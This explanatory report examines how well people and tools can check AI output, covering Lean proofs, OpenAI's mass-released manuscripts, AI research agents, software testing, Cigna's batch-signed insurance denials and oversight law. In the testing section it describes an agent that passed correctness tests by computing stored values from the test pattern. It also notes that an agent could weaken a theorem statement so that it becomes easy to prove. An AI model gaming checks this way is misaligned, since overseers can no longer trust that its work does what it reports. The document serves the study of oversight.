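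This reply works when there is an objection to check, but it doesn't help if the critic never mentions the fault. Genuine evidence can also mislead if somebody has selected it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong decisions after a session with a single human expert, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer. The software had verified every quotation, but it could not supply the ones the expert left out. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, selective quotation misled some people even though they had the whole text.

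Some objections are easy to confirm, but their importance is hard to judge. When the experts for *Tampered ML* did not confirm a flaw, they usually agreed that the method had changed but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. A reviewer without their training might mistake a true statement about an unusual choice for proof of a flaw.

The reviewer may also carry out the check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a single model, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Suppose a wrong program passes a test 20% of the time, and the reviewer misreads one failed test in ten as a pass. The reviewer will then miss the fault 28% of the time with one test, but only about 2% of the time with three unrelated tests. If all three tests of a billing program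 leave out refunds, however, they are hardly better than one.

Finally, an argument can be too long to check. A model could defend a wrong conclusion with 200 plausible steps, one of them false, and an opponent might be unable to find the false step even if it can tell that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues mention a proposed form of debate meant to reduce the problem, but that work is theoretical. Until it works in practice, the reviewer again has to trust one side, unless a computer can check the argument step by step, as it can with some mathematical proofs.

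## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and research papers that it cannot

A computer can find the one false step among 200 plausible ones if somebody writes the argument in a language precise enough for it to check. Programs that check such arguments are called proof assistants, and OpenAI publishes many of its models' mathematical proofs in one called Lean. In Lean, the formal statement is the theorem written as code, and the proof object is the complete argument. A small program called the kernel checks whether the argument proves the statement.

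Suppose somebody wants to prove that 12 is even, and Lean's library already contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even. That earlier proof works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. The new proof object gives the function 12 and the fact that 12 = 4 × 3. The kernel checks that 4 × 3 is 12, that this is the kind of proof the function needs, and that the result matches the statement. If the proof object supplied the fact that 12 is a multiple of 3 instead, the kernel would reject it. A long proof consists of many steps like this one.

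People and AI models rarely write these steps out, and instead write short commands that generate the proof object. A faulty command doesn't matter, because the kernel checks the output. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to check whether each step follows, whether the author forgot a case, or whether the model's explanation of its reasoning is honest. The kernel also applies the same checks to the millionth line as to the first, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

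Two shortcuts could still make an incomplete proof look complete. The word `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an author can add an axiom, an assumption that Lean takes as given. Lean warns about `sorry` and can list the axioms behind any theorem, so both are easy to check. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry`. The remaining risk is a fault in the kernel, which is one reason to keep it small.

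### A true theorem about the wrong thing

The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its payment software never overdraws an account, and an agent returns this:

`theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) : 0 ≤ balance - payment := Nat.zero_le _`

The part before `:=` is the statement and the part after it is the proof. A manager might think the statement guarantees that the balance after any payment is at least zero. The kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem does not rule out an overdraft.

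`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If the account holds £2 and the software pays out £3, the theorem is still true of Lean's arithmetic, but the account is £1 overdrawn. The proof relies only on the fact that no natural number is less than zero, and doesn't use the balance or the payment.

If the company replaces `Nat` with `Int`, which includes negative numbers, 2 − 3 equals −1. The statement is then false, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. A reviewer would have found the problem in a minute by putting 2 and 3 into the original statement, but would first have had to suspect that the minus sign could mean something unusual.

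Conditions that nothing can meet cause a similar problem. A theorem about every even prime number greater than 2 is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. In a long formal statement, the contradiction may be spread over several definitions. The reviewer can guard against this by asking for an example that meets all the conditions. It also helps if a person settles the statement before the agent starts work, since an agent that writes both the statement and the proof can succeed by making the statement easier to prove.

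### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

For the ten results in August, OpenAI's staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems.

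*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more Lean proofs as it obtained them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI acknowledged that the other results had been verified to varying degrees and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. The mathematicians who advised the company on the release did not endorse the findings.

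OpenAI already knew that the remaining manuscripts would be hard to check. In February, it had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of proof attempts on ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that none of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

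Because the manuscripts build on one another, a mistake in one can affect others that rely on it. One 62-page paper concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about the paper. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance of being right.

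thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. That is some evidence, but only for manuscripts that people can follow. Melissa Lee's article for The Conversation, which 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* summarises, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Referees who give up on a paper don't find its errors.

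A Lean proof lets people rely on a theorem before they understand why it is true, though it doesn't make the paper readable. One manuscript with a Lean proof proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve certain optimisation problems even approximately. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, began reading the paper and told her husband that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson was nevertheless fairly sure that the conjecture was now a theorem.

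72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The result had simplified his own work, but by late November the proof had not yet passed verification, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof turned out to be wrong, his simplification would fail too.

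### Reading nine lines instead of 199 pages

A reviewer of the Lean proofs has to check only that the formal statements match the original problems, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that they did. The work this takes varies enormously. One of the most important manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement has nine lines and takes its definition of the zeta function from Lean's public library. They see little room for a trick, and somebody outside OpenAI has already rerun Lean's check of the proof.

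A mathematician can read nine lines in a morning. The library's definition also deserves more trust than a new one, because other people have used it and would probably have noticed an error. When a problem involves ideas that the library lacks, the author has to write new definitions, and the reviewer has to judge each one.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how difficult that can be. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous open questions, asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and has a further property called a mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, existence. Five outside physicists then compared the formal statement with the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said on 10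 November that they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

The physicists could reach a verdict without understanding the proof because the kernel had checked it, but their verdict on the statement is in dispute. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem doesn't accept this as a solution to the existence part unless the author also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. The objection is about what the word "existence" was supposed to mean, which no kernel can settle, and it doesn't allege any error in the million lines.

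Lean also cannot determine whether a result matters or whether people can follow its proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem description, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that mathematicians need to know not only that something is true but why.

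### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A reviewer may also assume that a Lean proof shows that the accompanying paper is correct. In September OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they did not match. For example, one of the paper's intermediate results states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves.

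This probably doesn't affect the answer to the main problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere would be relying on a claim that the kernel never checked. The Lean proof guarantees its own theorem and whatever the code proves along the way, but somebody has to compare the paper with the code, line by line, before that guarantee extends to the paper.

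### Research that no kernel can check

Most research makes claims about the world, which no formal proof can establish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when experts judge such work. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

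The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, a paper about the personas that language models adopt scored 2. The other, about detecting when a model's input data has drifted from what the model was built for, scored 1. The reviewers were confident or certain of their verdicts.

Both papers failed, but not for lack of technical skill. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and wrote code that anyone could use to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Such code is the closest thing empirical research has to a certificate. It shows that the experiments gave the reported results, but not that they were the right experiments to run.

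In the paper on drifting data, the agent tried six measures based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such measure would. Viet Nguyen, the expert who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Lean's kernel would reject the same inference in a mathematical proof, since a fact about six cases doesn't establish a fact about all cases. But in a research paper the claim is written in ordinary English, and only a reader who knows what else the agent could have tried will see how little evidence supports it.

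The experts found other faults of judgment. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and had abandoned good ideas after one weak experiment. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers were hard to read, even though the researchers had asked for a clearer rewrite, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

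Automated reviews caught many of these problems. In fifteen rounds of revision, a separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final comments included the objection about the six measures. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

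The experts' verdicts may be biased, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample of two papers is also very small. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not describe current agents. Researchers can still repeat the method with any new model and any unpublished paper.

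Kirgis and colleagues write that such grading also takes days, which is why they studied only two papers, and the reviewers had already worked on their questions for months. Suppose a review takes three working days. If a laboratory's 100 agents each wrote one paper in six days, judging the papers would take 300 days of expert time, so the laboratory would need 50 experts working full-time every day to keep up.

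Ordinary peer review takes less time, but it is much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A laboratory could therefore submit many weak papers, wait for one to be accepted by chance and report only that one.

### How much a passing test proves

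Software lies between these two cases, because a program's behaviour depends on the world but a computer can check some of that behaviour. A passing test proves that the program is right for one input. For a function that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255, a company can test all 65,536 pairs, and passing them all amounts to a proof. With 64-bit numbers, the usual size in modern software, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, so the company has to test a sample.

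If a fault affects a share q of inputs and the company draws n test inputs at random, the probability that every test misses the fault is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 would go undetected about 90% of the time with 1,000 tests, and about 5% of the time with 30,000. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble real payments and that the program treats a test like any other input.

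An agent can break that second assumption without being told to. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the agent's program calculated each value from that pattern instead of saving it. More tests with the same pattern would also have passed, however many were run, but the program would have lost real customers' data.

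A formal proof covers every input, but only for the requirements and conditions that people have written down. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three gaps, which the table illustrates with software that pays suppliers.

| Gap | Example | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap: the check misses a violation of a written requirement | The software pays an unlisted account when an invoice has two pages, and no test has two pages | Yes |
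| Requirement gap: the written requirements differ from what people want | The rule allows payments only to accounts in the supplier file, but doesn't restrict who may change the file | No |
| Model gap: the real world differs from the conditions the check assumes | The proof assumes that the bank's name check always replies | No |

Closing the evaluation gap is valuable, and engineers have done it for real systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. A reviewer of such software doesn't need to look for unusual inputs that break a written rule. But an agent could copy the fraudster's account number from the email into the supplier file and then pay the £18,400 without breaking the rule in the table, so a correct proof that it follows the rule would not prevent the loss.

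Writing a longer specification helps, but people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to require a key-value store to store values. More AI reviewers would not have solved this, since they would all have checked the program against the same incomplete requirements.

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the general rule. A company can therefore show the clerk what the software would do in selected situations, such as paying an account that was added to the supplier file four minutes ago. If the clerk objects, an engineer can turn the objection into a new requirement that the computer checks from then on. The clerk then makes that judgment once instead of for every payment, though somebody first has to think of the situation or learn of it from a payment that went wrong.

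## Insurance denials signed in batches, and laws that require a human decision

A company can decide a question once and have software apply the answer to every later case, unless the law requires a person to judge each one. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, applied a fixed rule and still had a doctor sign every denial. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, some anonymous.

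### How a claim became a denial

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments, each paired with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. A claim arrives after the patient has had the treatment, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, the software can approve payment automatically. Otherwise, it flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna.

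According to the former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 claims took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. At five minutes each, a full-time doctor could have reviewed about 4,200.

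Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials. His doctor had suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

### Why nobody opened the files

Cigna's medical directors were doctors judging routine tests, and they had the authority to approve a claim. They could have read the files and judged them, unlike the reviewers of long programs and mathematical papers discussed earlier, who often could not judge the work even with plenty of time. The system saved money because the directors did not read the files.

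In the usual process, staff enter a claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars too, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claims. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that having doctors review each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

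A 2014 decision shows how much Cigna's savings depended on skipping the review. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, having until then paid for every such test without looking at the file. Its staff had estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Properly reviewing those claims at even $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save.

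The medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that their pay depended on it, but a doctor who opened every file would have fallen far behind colleagues on the one measure they all saw. Scoring them on wrong denials would have rewarded different behaviour, but someone would first have had to identify those denials.

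Appeals were a poor way to find mistaken PxDx denials. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal one. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public programme mainly for older people. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of the refusals they appealed were overturned. The 80% can't serve as an error rate for PxDx, because those refusals are a different kind of decision and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

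A low number of reversals would prove little about whether the denials were right. If 5% of patients with a PxDx denial appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse 4% of its denials, and the other 96% would stand whether they were right or wrong.

Van Terheyden did appeal, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Reading the file does not guarantee a sensible decision, but the outside reviewer could not have corrected the denial without reading it.

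### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial never kept a patient from receiving care because the review came after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

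Cigna gave its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. According to Cigna, a medical director reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

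There is a reasonable defence of signing denials in batches. If a coverage policy pays for a test only with certain diagnoses, and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have nothing to add. Muney likewise said that PxDx identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Careful doctors had already considered the evidence when they wrote the policy, and reading 300,000 files to confirm that two codes don't match would waste doctors' time.

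But that is an argument for denying the claims automatically and telling patients so. A doctor's signature under the words "not medically necessary" suggests that the doctor considered the patient's case. A code can be incomplete or wrong, and a patient's history can justify an unusual test. A doctor who sees only the two codes and the policy has the same information as the software and can disagree with it only by questioning the policy.

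### What the court has decided so far

Members of health plans that Cigna administers sued the company in California in July 2023. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used its PxDx algorithm. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd answered that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

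He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. No court has yet found that the doctors failed to review the claims.

The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they offered none to the contrary. The other three could still claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. One of those two left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two plaintiffs remain.

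By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to file their request to represent all affected members. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica described. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

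### California's SB 1120

The plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaking an older California rule that allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has added requirements for software since January 2025. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) calls this law by its popular name, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", and says it is in line with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans.

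Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision by reviewing and considering what the patient's doctor recommended, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. The law therefore requires a human decision and also specifies what the clinician has to look at. A medical director who saw only two codes and a policy would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

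The law also covers "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. In *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, Yoo and Harned interpret the law as applying to reviews before and after treatment, and PxDx reviews come after treatment.

The software must take account of the patient's history and circumstances and not rely solely on data about groups. Insurers must disclose how they use and oversee the software, review its performance periodically and let regulators inspect it. The state can impose a penalty for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

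The law could still let reviews become a formality again. It sets deadlines for insurers, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but it sets no minimum time for a doctor's review and no limit on the number of cases. A doctor could open each file for three seconds and claim to have considered it. The words "where applicable" might let an insurer argue that a patient's history is irrelevant to a routine blood test. The periodic review covers the software, so an insurer could measure the software's accuracy closely without recording how often doctors disagree with it.

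State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Many Americans with job-based health insurance are in such plans.

Arizona legislators tried to describe the doctor's judgment more closely in House Bill 2175, which they passed in 2025 and which took effect in mid-2026. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. This rules out signing in batches, but a regulator would still need records of what each doctor opened, and for how long, to tell whether the doctor agreed independently or signed automatically.

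### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

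Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. European data protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

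In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company ran the automated system and another employed the person who used its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

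The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the lender, who usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

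Several agents might assess a loan application, an orchestrator combine their findings into "decline", and a loan officer press a button to confirm. If the officer almost always follows the recommendation, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the combined result may already be the decision, in which case the bank could not avoid Article 22 by pointing to the officer's role. The clerk's £18,400 payment would normally fall outside this rule, because Article 22 protects individuals and the supplier is a company.

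The Court did not define how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. As with the 97% approval rate in coding, a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to settle the question. A court would learn more from cases where the score was wrong, and from whether the officer had the information to notice the error.

Even when Article 22 applies, its main remedy for the applicant is another reviewer. If that reviewer has the same screen and the same 36 seconds as the first, the applicant gains very little. The second reviewer can repeat the first one's mistake, as Van Terheyden's second Cigna doctor did.

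### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

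Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable a reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The list is written for one system with one output, so each item raises a question when several agents produce a combined result.

| The reviewer must be able to | What remains open with several agents |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Whether this means each agent or only the group as a whole |
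| Remain aware of automation bias | Whether the reviewer needs a warning that agents can agree because they share a source |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether the reviewer must see the separate answers or only the merged one |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether the reviewer can reject one agent's finding and have the rest redone |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Whether stopping the orchestrator must also stop the agents it has started |

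A company could meet a narrow reading of all five and still give the clerk the sentence "All three agents confirm that the account belongs to the supplier". The clerk could interpret it, override it and press stop without ever learning that one agent had found a different account. Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a reading based on that aim would require the software to pass on the disagreement. Regulators and courts will have to choose between these readings, since the article does not mention agents or merged results.

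The statute is unusual in mentioning automation bias, and lawmakers deserve credit for recognising that reviewers defer to machines. But awareness of the bias is a modest goal. Skitka's students knew their computer aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. An organisation could give its staff a short course on the bias and leave their workload unchanged.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

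Two checks help only if the second person would catch some of what the first one misses. Like agents that share a source, two reviewers who rely on the same blurred photograph and the same "98% match" label will probably make the same mistakes. The word "separately" suggests independence, but the article does not bar the second reviewer from knowing the first one's answer. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, add that automatic records of the two verifications may be enough, so the checks could amount to two quick clicks recorded in a log.

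Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amendments that postponed it took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated, such as medical devices.

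Even then, Article 14 would not protect many of the reviewers discussed so far. Paying a supplier's invoice is not on the list of high-risk uses. For health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims handling. A system like PxDx might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires an ability to infer, and software that looks up pairs on a list written by people may only be following their rules.

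### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that closing the gaps in these laws with tighter wording would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made without a person, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

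His first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. They tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they overrule one, they often make the decision worse. Explanations and training have not reliably solved this. The later experiments on coding agents and approval screens support him on the first point.

The second objection follows from the first. If officials can't detect an algorithm's faults, requiring them to review its decisions can make it acceptable to the public without making it any safer. Suppose a government wants an algorithm to decide who receives a benefit, but many people consider it too unreliable or unfair. The government answers these critics by promising that an official will review every decision, then puts the algorithm into use without fixing its faults. Green argues that such a policy also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility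 to the official.

Elish (2019) described this shift in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

Medical directors signed Cigna's denial letters, but other people decided on the list, the volume and the scorecard. California requires insurers to give a patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. This is useful if that professional has considered the case. A medical director who signed 60,000 denials in a month could not remember any of them, and could have reviewed them properly only by refusing to work at the pace the company expected.

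Green would instead require institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone relies on it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision and, if it proposes human review as a safeguard, show evidence that people can perform that review. The public could then examine the justification, which would need approval through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. If the evidence showed that reviewers couldn't catch the algorithm's errors, the agency would have to improve the algorithm or do without it.

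This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the approval could become a formality. A committee reading a vendor's 300-page evaluation, like a clerk reading a merged report, has too little time and relies on information that someone else selected. But the committee makes one decision about a system instead of thousands about individual cases, and it can hire experts and wait for more evidence. Green wrote about governments. The public doesn't vote on a private company's software, so a regulator would have to approve it instead.

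A weak reviewer can still help. The hypothetical clerk who catches half of the harmful payments prevents losses. Green's argument is strongest when a system is adopted because human review was promised, since the promise may then lead to all of the system's errors while the review catches only half of them.

### What regulators can answer

Regulators' best response has been to stop accepting a person's presence as proof of oversight. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under this test, a decision signed after 1.2 seconds would probably still count as solely automated.

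In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, also rejects the assumption that putting a person into a process is enough to prevent harm. In draft guidance on meaningful human intervention published the same year, the Dutch data protection authority asks organisations to consider the reviewer's time, the design of the screen and who is accountable for the process, and warns against purely symbolic intervention. Critics of oversight accuse lawmakers of ignoring largely the same conditions.

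Regulators can also argue that a legal duty gives people something to enforce. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case could challenge the signatures because their plans promised a decision by a medical director and California law required one by a clinician. Without those requirements, Cigna could have let the software deny the claims, and the plaintiffs would have needed another legal argument. When a company fulfils such a duty only on paper, a judge can still rule that it has not complied.

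The UK Act also gives companies less reason to have doctors sign denials in batches and pretend that a doctor reviewed each case, because it allows them to make many significant decisions automatically, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Companies can then use their reviewers for the people who object. But human review helps only those people, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to object.

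None of this fully answers Green's first objection. The guidance lists conditions that make good review more likely, but doesn't show that reviewers with time, training and authority will catch enough errors. Participants in the ledger study had the facts and no time limit, and they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

Regulators could meet the objection by asking for test results. An insurer could take 200 claims that its software had wrongly flagged for denial, with files that clearly justified payment, add them to its doctors' ordinary queue, and count how many the doctors denied. If they signed 190 of the denials, their authority and training would not matter much. Neither SB 1120 nor Article 14 requires such a test, but a European regulator could reasonably ask for one before accepting that people can "effectively" oversee a system.
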